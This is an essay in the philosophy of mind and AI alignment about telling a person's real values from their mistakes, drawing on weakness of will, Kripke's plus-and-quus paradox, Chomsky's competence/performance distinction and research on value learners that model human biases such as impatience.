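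May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, tested this by asking people how far they agreed that someone in a story "displays weakness of will", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one experiment the stories concerned a dieter who eats doughnuts, two married women who start affairs and a boy who loses his nerve before a football game. As these differ in many ways, another experiment used four versions of a single story about a man whose doctor has advised him not to skydive. The average ratings were:

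| What the person goes against | Various stories (97 people) | Skydiving (274 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Acting against a judgement and breaking a resolution each raised ratings of weakness of will, so Holton's original claim was wrong, as he concedes. But neither alone made most people confident that the person was weak-willed.

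Ratings also depended on whether people disapproved of the act. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who resolves to stay in and study but goes out with his friends. When he had planned to read French literature, the average rating was 5.23 if they went for pizza and a film, and 5.73 if they went drinking and picked fights with immigrants. When he had planned to read Nazi texts, the averages were 4.89 and 5.52. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a loose cluster of features with no strict definition. So when Ruth's friends call her weak-willed, they may partly be expressing disapproval of smoking, and an interpreter shouldn't treat the remark as just a report about her mind.

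Holton's account still has an advantage for an interpreter. Ruth's resolution leaves traces, such as a date circled on the calendar or a box of nicotine patches, and her giving it up is an ordinary change of mind, which an interpreter can explain without dividing her mind into parts. It is harder to tell whether she gave it up *too* readily or sensibly reconsidered it.

### Delusions and fragments

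Lisa Bortolotti argued in 2009 that beliefs need not be rational. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet some never look for the missing person and go on living with the supposed impostor. If a belief has to fit the evidence and guide action, these people seem not to believe what they say. Bortolotti answers that ordinary prejudices and superstitions often fit the evidence and guide action just as poorly, yet nobody doubts that they are beliefs. On her view, an interpreter has to make people intelligible, and can do so without making them rational.

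Her argument is strong against anyone who tests beliefs for rationality one at a time, but Davidson holds that no belief is irrational by itself. He takes irrationality to be a conflict among a person's attitudes, including standards that anyone with beliefs must largely follow. A Capgras patient still has the background of true beliefs that Davidson thinks a person needs in order to be mistaken, since she knows what a husband is and what an impostor would be.

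Other philosophers divide the mind without supposing that its parts work against each other. Lewis wrote in 1982 that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he had no motive for holding them all. His beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments guided him on different occasions. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea by asking what information a person can use for each task. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one.

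Fragmentation might explain some of Ruth's lapses. She may be able to recite the statistics on lung cancer in a quiz but not think of them when someone offers her a cigarette. Aristotle similarly explained akrasia as a temporary loss of access to what one knows. Davidson replied that this leaves out the central case, in which the person is clearly aware of the better course when she acts.

### How many parts does Ruth have?

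An interpreter who may divide a mind however he likes can explain any behaviour. Suppose a friend records whether Ruth smokes on each of a hundred evenings, and she smokes on 30. The interpreter proposes that one part of her always wants to smoke, another never does, and whichever is in charge decides what she does. If he may choose which part is in charge each evening, his theory fits any possible record. It also fails Dennett's test for a real pattern, which requires a description shorter than the data. The most efficient list of the evenings on which she smoked takes about 88 bits, and the theory doesn't shorten it, because the interpreter must list the same evenings to say when the smoking part was in charge.

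He needs a rule for when each part takes over. Suppose Ruth drank alcohol on 30 of the evenings, and smoked on 27 of those and on 3 others. Someone who knows when she drank can describe her smoking with a short rule and six exceptions, which take about 33 bits. That is a real pattern, but it isn't yet evidence of a divided mind, because she may just like a cigarette with a drink.

Her other behaviour can help an interpreter tell whether she is acting against her judgement. On her way to the pub she gives her cigarettes to a friend and tells him not to return them, which she would hardly do if she simply liked smoking when she drank. An hour later she asks for them back. This might still be a change of mind, which Davidson thought less puzzling than a conflict at a single moment. Better evidence would be for her to hand over the rest of the packet while smoking a cigarette, because she would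 then be acting on her judgement and against it at the same time.

Even this doesn't require two parts, since Mele could say that Ruth wants this cigarette more than she thinks it is worth. Dividing her mind justifies the extra complication only if it helps us predict something further. If Ruth also regularly denied, when drunk, the risks she admits when sober, and this helped to predict how much she smoked, then positing a separate part would start to be justified.

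### Which of her desires are Ruth's?

Ruth's friend has her cigarettes in his pocket, and she is asking for them. Thinking of her as divided gives him two sets of desires to choose from but no reason to respect one over the other.

Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that what a person wants to want shows which of his desires he sides with. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him, so on Frankfurt's view he sides against the craving. Gary Watson objected that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. Davidson's account doesn't give it that authority either. He observes that when someone sets out to reform her own character, her reasons come from outside the desires she is trying to change. An addict's effort to quit therefore has the same structure as a lapse, because in both a mental state causes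 a change without being a reason for that change relative to what it changes.

But Davidson does point to a difference between Ruth's judgement and her craving. To judge that abstaining is better *all things considered*, she must already have weighed the pleasure of smoking against everything else, including her lungs and her daughter. Her craving involves no such weighing, which is a good reason for the friend to keep the packet.

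However, the strength of this reason depends on how well she weighed the considerations. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is convinced that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't. Most readers think Huck's affection for Jim reflects what Huck cares about better than his judgement does, because he gave Jim's freedom no weight in reaching that judgement. If Ruth had decided to quit only because her husband nagged her, and had never asked herself how much she enjoyed smoking, her friend would have less reason to side with her decision.

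## Kripke's problem: telling a mistake from a different rule

Ruth's friend regards her smoking as a lapse because he thinks she aims to quit. If she aimed to smoke only at parties, the same cigarette would not be a lapse. Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what makes an answer a mistake in following one rule rather than a correct application of another. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and presented it as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

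### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, though for most adults it is higher.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. He suggests that she has always meant a function Kripke calls quaddition, or quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

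*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks only what makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, but thinks that if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false. That fact has to single out addition even in cases she has never considered, and show why she is justified in answering 125. He lets her cite anything, including her private thoughts, and assumes she remembers it all perfectly, so if she finds nothing, the reason can't be that the fact is hidden from her. Unlike Quine, he doesn't limit the relevant facts to dispositions. A realist therefore can't answer him just by pointing to a state in the speaker's head, because the sceptic will ask what makes it a state of meaning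 plus.

She might say that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps contained 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction she gave herself would also need interpreting.

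### What she would have said

Her disposition to answer 125 is a more promising fact. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, she may have been disposed yesterday to answer 125 even though nobody asked. Dispositionalists hold that what a person means by a word consists in how she is disposed to use it.

This rules out the original quus but not every function like it. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas adding such long numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess,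 but nobody would say that she has the potential to be world champion.

Ordinary mistakes cause more trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a man who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 because he regularly forgets to carry. We can call him Owen and suppose that he writes down the last digit of each column's total and forgets the rest.

| Question | Plus | Quus | Adding without carrying |
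|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 38 | 28 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 15 |

Some people deliberately add without carrying. Code clerks have combined messages with keys this way because the recipient can then undo each digit separately. A clerk who adds 19 and 19 this way and writes 28 has made no mistake.

There are 5,050 sums of two whole numbers that come to less than 100 (counting 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 separately), and 2,025 of them require carrying. If Owen always forgets to carry, he is either adding and getting 40% of these sums wrong, or following the clerk's rule and getting them all right. A dispositionalist who identifies the rule from his answers has to say he is following the clerk's rule and that 28 is correct, whereas most of us would say he is bad at adding.

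Going by his most frequent answers doesn't help. Suppose he forgets to carry 60% of the time in March and, after some practice, 40% of the time in April. By that test, he meant the clerk's function in March and addition in April. Owen would say he had been trying to do the same thing all along and had got better at it.

Kripke thinks the underlying problem is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas meaning plus by "+" settles what she *should* say.

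### What he would say if he made no mistakes

It doesn't help to ask what Owen would answer if he made no mistakes, because we would need to know which rule he is following to know what counts as a mistake. If he is adding, his mistake is forgetting to carry, and without it he would answer 38. If he is following the clerk's rule, carrying would be a mistake, and he would still answer 28.

Kripke considers two ways of describing the ideal conditions. A dispositionalist could describe them physically, by imagining someone with more brain matter and a much longer life. Kripke objects that nobody knows what such a person would do. She might go mad, or start answering according to a quus-like rule. Or the dispositionalist could imagine that she can carry out her intentions for very large numbers. She would then give the sum if she intended to add, but the question is whether she intended to add.

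The objection to the physical description is the weaker of the two, because chemists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would be true of a gas whose molecules took up no room. But they can define an ideal gas without assuming the law they want to test, while it is hard to define ideal conditions for Owen without assuming that he means to add.

Kripke similarly argues that someone can't settle which function she means by building a machine to embody it and pointing to its output. A real machine has a limited number of parts, its wires can melt and its gears can slip. Whether it has then malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. An adding machine that never carries is broken if its designer wanted ordinary sums, but it works correctly if he wanted it for a cipher that uses addition without carrying. Dennett thought there might be no answer to which of a simple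 device's responses are errors. Kripke allows that the designer's intention can settle this, but the sceptic can then ask what makes it that intention and not another.

### Going back to correct the bill

In practice we would tell whether Owen had made a mistake by watching what else he does. If he counts out two heaps of 19 marbles, gets 38 and goes back to change his answer, he was probably trying to add. The code clerk would keep her answer of 28. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends dispositionalism along these lines, appealing to a person's second-order dispositions to keep her use of a word consistent. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections assume that each word gets its meaning from a single disposition, and that a theory based on all of a person's dispositions together can survive them.

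This seems the right account of how we tell Owen from the clerk, but it is a weaker answer to the sceptic. It doesn't cover numbers too large for anyone to check. People's dispositions to correct themselves can also be faulty, since a confident friend might talk Owen out of a right answer. A theorist who counts only the good corrections has to identify them without assuming which rule Owen is following.

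Other dispositionalists suggest that Owen does have a disposition to add but something stops it from showing, just as arsenic is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has also taken an antidote. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that at least some of what interferes with a person's rule-following is relatively permanent and part of the person. This is a good reply in Owen's case. We can remove an antidote and watch the arsenic work, but if Owen's forgetfulness is a lasting feature of his brain, it is unclear why his "real" disposition should be the one he would have without it.

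Jared Warren offered a more careful defence in 2020. On his account, someone means plus if in normal situations she is stably disposed to give the sum. Situations are normal when nothing interferes with her general thinking, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. Warren also builds the disposition to do a long calculation out of dispositions to do its parts, which helps because small errors accumulate. Someone who gets each column right 99.9% of the time will get a thousand-column sum right only about 37% of the time, yet her handling of single columns still shows what she is trying to do.

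The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a woman who gives the sum in normal situations might still mean some other function and be answering wrongly. To exclude every such function, Warren would apparently have to add that in normal situations she means plus. He could reply that meaning plus consists in having that disposition, much as being water consists in being H₂O. Nobody has to define "H₂O" so as to exclude every other liquid that water might have been. The encyclopedia anticipates this reply and answers that Warren still has to give a reason to think he can specify the right conditions without mentioning meaning.

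Owen seems to me a harder case for Warren than the infinite list of other functions. He may be sober, rested and thinking clearly about everything else when he forgets to carry. Warren would then have to say either that Owen doesn't mean plus or that forgetting to carry is a kind of interference. But the only obvious reason to call it interference is that Owen is trying to add.

Lane raises a more basic objection in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*. Dispositionalists assume that a person uses the same sign on different occasions, but what makes two marks on paper the same sign is also a question about what counts as going on in the same way.

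### Simplicity and biology

Kripke argues that the simplicity of plus doesn't establish that she means plus rather than quus, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about. It is also implausible that she works out what she means by comparing hypotheses about her past. In Owen's case, "he adds without carrying" is no more complicated than "he adds but always forgets to carry", and it leaves no errors to explain. Relying on simplicity would therefore rule out quus, but it would also turn Owen's mistakes into correct answers. Lewis's appeal to naturalness, which favours addition over quaddition, may have the same limitation, since the clerk's rule treats every column alike.

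Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks to biology for a standard of correctness. When a male hoverfly sees a speck move across its field of view, it turns by an amount that depends on how the speck's image moves. This often, but not always, brings it to a female. On Millikan's account, the turn's biological purpose is determined by what went right in the past, not by the fly's current dispositions. That purpose is to reach a female, so a chase that ends at a drifting seed has failed even if the fly turned exactly as its nerves disposed it to.

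Our ancestors weren't selected for adding three-digit numbers, but Millikan allows an individual's own history to matter too. This works well for Owen, because his teachers taught him to carry and he learned arithmetic to get sums right. It works less well against the sceptic, because every successful hoverfly chase in the past also fits the rule "reach the female, unless it is after the year 3000". Millikan can answer that reaching females explains why hoverflies had offspring and the odd rule doesn't. That is plausible, but it relies on some reason to prefer explanations in terms of ordinary properties, so biology alone doesn't answer the sceptic.

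### Agreeing with the grocer

Kripke thinks Wittgenstein accepted that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands. If meaning requires such a fact, "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", which Kripke considers intolerable. His sceptical solution is to ask instead when we are entitled to say that someone means plus, and what use it is to say so. We may say it of Owen if his answers agree with ours often enough, and if his wrong answers look like attempts at the same procedure. Answering 28 to 19 + 19 passes, because we can see where he went wrong, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not. Such judgements help us decide whom to rely on, for example when we ask a grocer for five apples.

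It follows that a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule. If Robinson Crusoe had lived alone since birth, whatever answer seemed right to him would be right, so he could never make a mistake. Blackburn replies that the same is true of a community, since there is nobody else to correct it. A community's dispositions are also finite, so they too fail to distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for enormous numbers. Wright (1984) agrees that the community is no better off than the individual with respect to objective meaning. Communities also make mistakes. If a plastic shell on a beach would fool everyone who saw it, everyone is disposed to call it a shell even though it is plastic.

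Boghossian argues that the sceptical solution undermines itself. The solution explains talk of meaning as a useful practice with rules for when to say "Owen means plus". But if there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, there are no facts about whether people follow the rules of that practice either.

Kripke's account convincingly describes how people separate errors from odd rules. A teacher recognises in a pupil's work a procedure she shares, and so decides that he is adding badly. But she could be wrong about a pupil who had secretly learned the clerk's rule, and it is hard to explain how if no fact about him settles which rule he is following.

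Some philosophers therefore stop trying to explain meaning in other terms. Scott Soames took the sceptic to be demanding facts that determine the facts about content without involving content themselves. That is most of the challenge, but Kripke also considers the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, not made of anything simpler. He calls this view desperate because it leaves it a mystery how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many cases. Boghossian thinks Kripke never shows anything wrong with such states, and is inclined to treat the contents of thoughts as basic. If Boghossian is right, there is a fact about whether Owen is adding, but an interpreter is no closer to knowing how to find it.

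### The nearer reward

Desires raise a version of Owen's problem. Suppose Petra always takes $100 today over $110 next week. She may care less about money that she has to wait for, in which case she is getting what she wants. Or she may care about both equally and let the nearer sum distract her. Let *d* be how much she values a dollar next week compared with a dollar today, and let *b* be how much of that value influences her decision. She takes the money today whenever

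*d* × *b* × 110 < 100.

If *d* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, she values next week's $110 at $88 and chooses without error. If *d* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, she values it at the full $110 but chooses as if it were worth $88. Her consistency in taking the nearer sum doesn't show which is true, just as Owen's consistency doesn't show whether he is adding. Asking what she would choose if she made no mistakes is circular in the same way, because taking the $100 is a mistake only if *b* is less than 1, which is what we are trying to find out.

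The sceptic's original question also applies to desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, smoking one brand of cigar satisfies a desire for that brand and smoking another doesn't. So we can ask what makes Petra's desire a desire for money, rather than for money until she turns seventy and buttons after that.

But a desire doesn't determine which choices are correct in the way that a meaning determines which answers are correct. If "+" means plus, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 whatever the speaker wants. Someone who wants a cigar can turn one down without making a mistake if she wants healthy lungs more. She can also stop wanting cigars overnight without making a mistake. A choice is a mistake only in relation to everything a person wants and believes at the time, so an interpreter can't identify Petra's errors from one desire alone.

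The contrast is smaller if meaning imposes only conditional requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only requirements of this kind. If the woman intends to use "+" as she did before, she should answer 125. Similarly, if Petra wants as much money as possible, she should wait.

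Several replies to Kripke work less well for desires. We expect people to agree about sums, so Owen's disagreement with everyone else is reasonable evidence of error. But desires normally differ from person to person, and an interpreter who relied on agreement would treat every unusual desire as a mistake. Biological purpose is no better a guide, since a couple who use contraception are not failing to get what they want.

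That leaves Petra's own corrections. She might regret taking the $100 and ask her bank to hold her money for a week in future. Owen can check his answer by counting a heap of marbles, which contains 38 whatever he thinks, but Petra has no comparable check. If she regrets her choice on Tuesday and makes the same choice again on Friday, an interpreter needs some other reason to treat the regret as the correction and the choice as the error.

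## Separating competence from performance as a way to separate values from biases

Linguists can often identify a speaker's errors by her own standards. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of her language, from her performance, what she actually says and understands, which can suffer from tiredness, distraction or limited memory. If the distinction also applied to desires, Petra's values would be her competence. An interpreter could then treat her choice of $100 today over $110 next week as a performance error, but only if he could show that it was one.

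### A sentence that needs paper

Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, give a sentence that is probably grammatical but doesn't sound it: "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." Most people who hear it will give up, but they can work it out on paper. If he wanted a car, the sentence becomes "What what the car cost would buy in Germany was amazing". If the car cost $20,000, it becomes "What $20,000 would buy in Germany was amazing", which is ordinary English.

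At each step the reader replaced a phrase with a simpler one of the same kind. This taught her no new grammar, so she already knew the rules she needed. Her difficulty was keeping track of three unfinished clauses at once. No amount of time or paper would let her parse the ungrammatical string "Amazing Germany what was in".

Memory limits can also make people accept sentences that break the rules of their own grammar. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that readers rated some nested sentences with a missing verb no worse than complete ones. An example is "The book that the student who the librarian had confused was missing a page." It sounds passable until the reader notices that "the student" has no verb.

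Arithmetic is a similar case. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. For the same numbers in ascending order, it was 512. The right answer is 40,320. Most of these people could presumably have found it with a pencil and a few minutes, using rules they already knew, so nobody would conclude from their estimates that they can't multiply.

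The distinction is convincing in these cases because time, paper and prompting all lead a person to the same answer, which she then accepts as the one she was looking for.

### Cohen's argument that competence cannot be irrational

L. Jonathan Cohen used the distinction to defend human reason against experiments like the one about Linda. He thought we discover how people ought to reason by collecting their intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. (This is a version of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed for ethics.) A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence will do the same thing with the same intuitions, so the two inquiries must arrive at the same principles. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and we would have to revise our standards to match.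 Cohen concluded that people's mistakes are always failures of performance.

The comparison with grammar strengthens Stich's objection that people's intuitions may differ. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct, but if people differ in how they reason, we do want to know who is right. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone. Stich rejects both answers because a stupid inference is still stupid even if it accords with someone's competence, or most people's. He thinks we give more weight to the intuitions of experts.

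Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), replies that the two inquiries don't use the same evidence. When we decide how people ought to reason, we also consider philosophical and scientific theories, which can lead us to overrule a common intuition. A psychologist describing how people do reason shouldn't correct the description in this way. Stein concludes that only empirical research can show whether people are rational.

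Cohen's defence is that logicians have to start from intuitions about particular cases, whatever logic is ultimately about, because they have no other evidence. That may be true, but people don't always keep the intuitions they start with. A gambler who takes a course in probability may come to reject her old belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Cohen could say that her competence included the correct rule all along, since she was able to recognise it. But then "competence" means whatever a person would accept after enough teaching, and we learn much less about how she reasons now from knowing her competence.

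Some errors in reasoning seem to be more than passing lapses. If all errors were passing lapses, a person who failed one test would be no more likely than anyone else to fail another. But when the same people take the card task and other tests of reasoning, their scores tend to correlate at between 0.25 and 0.40. Cohen could attribute this to lasting limits on memory, which he would also count as performance. But some errors persist despite the kinds of help that work for nested sentences. When people say they are 100% sure of their answers to hard factual questions, they are right only about 80% of the time. Samuels and colleagues report that neither warnings about overconfidence nor prizes of money or champagne make any significant difference.

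In a review of Stein's book for Times Higher Education, J. D. Kenyon suggests that people may still be rational in general and only prone to err in certain settings, since the rules of good reasoning are simpler than the patterns of error. But we can't always decide by simplicity, as the case of Owen and the code clerk showed. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, Stich (1991) concedes to Cohen that it is often hard to tell which of a person's answers reflect her competence.

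### Petra's plan to save

Chomsky's distinction fits desires better than it fits reasoning in one respect. We don't expect everyone to want the same things, just as we don't expect everyone to speak the same language, so an interpreter needs only Petra's own standard, though it is hard to find.

Suppose Petra's employer will pay her a bonus in ten weeks. She can have $100 then or $110 a week later. She plans to wait for the $110 and save it, but when the day comes she takes the $100 and spends it. Psychologists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first weeks of delay and more slowly after that. In the version used by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a reward is worth

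reward / (1 + *k* × delay).

If *k* is 0.25 per week, the two payments are worth the following to Petra as the day approaches:

| Weeks until she can take the $100 | $100 | $110 a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.57 | 29.33 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 88 |

Until six weeks before the payment, she prefers to wait, and after that she prefers the $100. An interpreter who wants to know which preference expresses her values could ask what she would choose with unlimited resources, what the mechanism behind her choice is for, or what she would endorse on reflection.

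**Unlimited resources.** If Petra took the $100 because she was in a hurry and misread the offer, more time would correct her, just as paper helps with the sentence about Germany. But the table contains no miscalculation. With unlimited time and memory, she could discount in exactly this way, know that she was doing it, and still take the $100. Her only mistake would be her belief, ten weeks earlier, that she was going to wait. We could get the opposite answer by counting self-control as a resource, but that assumes her impatience is a limitation, which is what we are trying to determine.

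The choices a person would make without her limitations may also be a poor guide for the person she is. If Petra always kept to her plans, she would have no use for an account that locks her money away, but the real Petra might need one. Samuels and colleagues discuss a related objection to ideal standards of reasoning, that nobody is obliged to do what they can't.

**What the mechanism is for.** Impatience may have helped our ancestors because food they left for later often rotted or went to someone else. If its purpose is to avoid losing rewards, it misfired when Petra took the $100, because her employer was certain to pay. She would then resemble the toad that swallows metal pellets. But one could also say its purpose is to take whatever is nearest, in which case it worked. Either way, Petra need not care about the mechanism's purpose, just as a couple who use contraception need not care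 that sex evolved for reproduction.

**Endorsement on reflection.** Petra could reflect on her principles and her particular judgements and try to make them consistent. She believes that a week's delay shouldn't matter much, but she is also glad she spent the money. She can't consistently keep both attitudes, but she could restore consistency by giving up either one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the same point about logic. Someone who notices that one of her beliefs implies a second claim need not accept the claim, because she may do better to drop the belief. Petra may decide that she should have waited if she has just read her bank statement, or that her plan was the mistake if she has been thinking about an aunt who saved for a retirement she didn't live to enjoy.

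The three approaches would lead a friend who wanted to help Petra with her next bonus to do different things:

| Way of drawing the line | Petra's mistake | What the friend should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time and memory | Expecting that she would wait | Let her take the $100 |
| What impatience is for (avoiding loss) | Treating a safe payment as a risky one | Encourage her to wait |
| Reflection, after the bank statement | Taking the $100 | Encourage her to wait |
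| Reflection, after thinking of her aunt | Planning to wait | Let her take the $100 |

### Machines that expect people to give in

A value learner that allows for Petra's impatience needs some such distinction between values and biases built in. An early example by Evans and colleagues takes many combinations of what a person wants, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future and how randomly she chooses, and calculates how probable each one is given what she does.

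Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she stops there instead. They call her naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. A program that allows only for random errors has trouble explaining Alice's behavior, because her route makes little sense whether she wants doughnuts or vegetables.

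If Alice is naive, we can learn a lot from her detour. Suppose, to simplify, that doughnuts are worth 10 to her, the shop is four steps away, the café is six, and she divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the doughnuts are worth 10/5 = 2. She heads for the café, so it must be worth more than 14 to her, because 14/7 is also 2. One step from the shop, the doughnuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the café is three steps away. She gives in, so the café must be worth less than 20, because 20/4 is also 5. If a perfectly patient person had gone straight to the doughnuts, we would have learned only that the café was worth less than 10 to her.

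Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. When 120 people knew that the person in the grid was familiar with the area and usually went to the café, they gave their highest ratings to the explanations that she had given in to temptation or had avoided it. Other participants, without this information, more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open. The program also gave these explanations higher probabilities. In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the 54% is also consistent with an even split.

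These results show that the program interprets people roughly as other people do, which is useful, but not that the program or those people are right about what Alice values. The program treats the undiscounted value of a meal as her preference and the discounting as her bias. As with Petra's choice of the nearer sum, someone else could use the same equations and call the discounted value Alice's preference. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a better standard than human judgement.

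Later research confirms that modelling a person's biases correctly matters. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from her behaviour. But they found that a biased person can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one if the learner models the bias correctly, as Alice does in the example.

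Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. An alternative is to have the machine learn the biases too, which Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), with mixed results. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate model of planning, and the model's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Learning biases also requires some assumption about people's errors to exclude perverse interpretations, such as that of the woman who wants to get soaked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and effort. This would narrow the possibilities, but like the test of unlimited resources, it attributes departures from the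 ideal to the difficulty of thinking, which may have nothing to do with Petra's impatience.

### Discovered or chosen?

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) use the term "normative assumptions" for the assumptions that a value learner must add to its observations. Such an assumption might be that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes, or that we should disregard her unconscious prejudices.

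Their simulation, though designed for another purpose, shows why such assumptions are needed. Simulated viewers are more likely to finish a video if it matches their preferences, such as a favorite genre, and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that knows both and picks the video a viewer is most likely to finish succeeds about 77% of the time, but leaves viewers worse off than if they had done something else. A system that picks the video closest to their preferences succeeds only about 46% of the time, but leaves them better off.

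However, the formula for whether a viewer finishes a video treats preferences and weaknesses the same way, so nobody could tell from the viewing records which were which. Gorman and Armstrong make the distinction themselves, by counting only the preferences towards the viewer's benefit. If they had counted the weaknesses instead, the system that supplied the best cliffhangers would have been the beneficial one.

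Richer evidence than viewing records would help. There are facts about whether Petra would still take the $100 after a night's sleep, whether she can predict that she will, and whether she regrets it a month later. For many mistakes, all such tests agree. If she picks the smaller payment because she misread a number, then more time, a reminder and later reflection will all lead her to the larger one, and we have discovered an error in much the same way as Chomsky's readers discover that a sentence is grammatical. When the tests disagree, as they do about her impatience, we can learn from further facts about Petra what each test implies, but not which test defines her values.

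Petra may choose one test if a machine asks her ten weeks before the bonus and another if it asks when the money is in front of her. This is a problem for letting her decide which test to use, though that seems reasonable since the values are hers.

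## What happens when a machine acts on one of several interpretations that fit equally well

A machine that manages Petra's money has to do something with her bonus before she has decided how to judge her impatience. If it has learned what she wants only by watching her, it will act on one of many interpretations that fit what she does, and acting on another might mean doing something quite different with the money.

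### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that everything a person does is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless.

The proof assumes that the observer knows her environment completely. He also knows what she would do in every situation that could arise in it, so he can already predict her perfectly and has nothing to gain from watching for longer. But he can't look inside her head, and he starts with no idea how well she turns her desires into actions.

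Three of the pairs that fit are so crude that they would fit anybody:

- Perfect rationality: the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- Perfect anti-rationality: the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest reward.
- Indifference: the reward is always 0, and the planner produces her behaviour anyway.

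If a woman who leaves her umbrella at home every Monday were perfectly rational, she would be getting exactly what she wants each time.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists with too many hypotheses usually prefer the simpler ones, but that preference does not eliminate these three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three crude pairs come close to that minimum because each adds only a few lines.

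A sensible pair takes more information because it has to separate what a person wanted from where she went wrong in every choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people would have to specify how much of each price was due to the digits. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, a crude pair adds 100 bits and a sensible pair adds 10,000. An observer who halves a pair's probability for every extra bit will favour the crude pair by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

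Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible pairs are longer. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them. Choosing one explanation therefore seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right pair was a single symbol.

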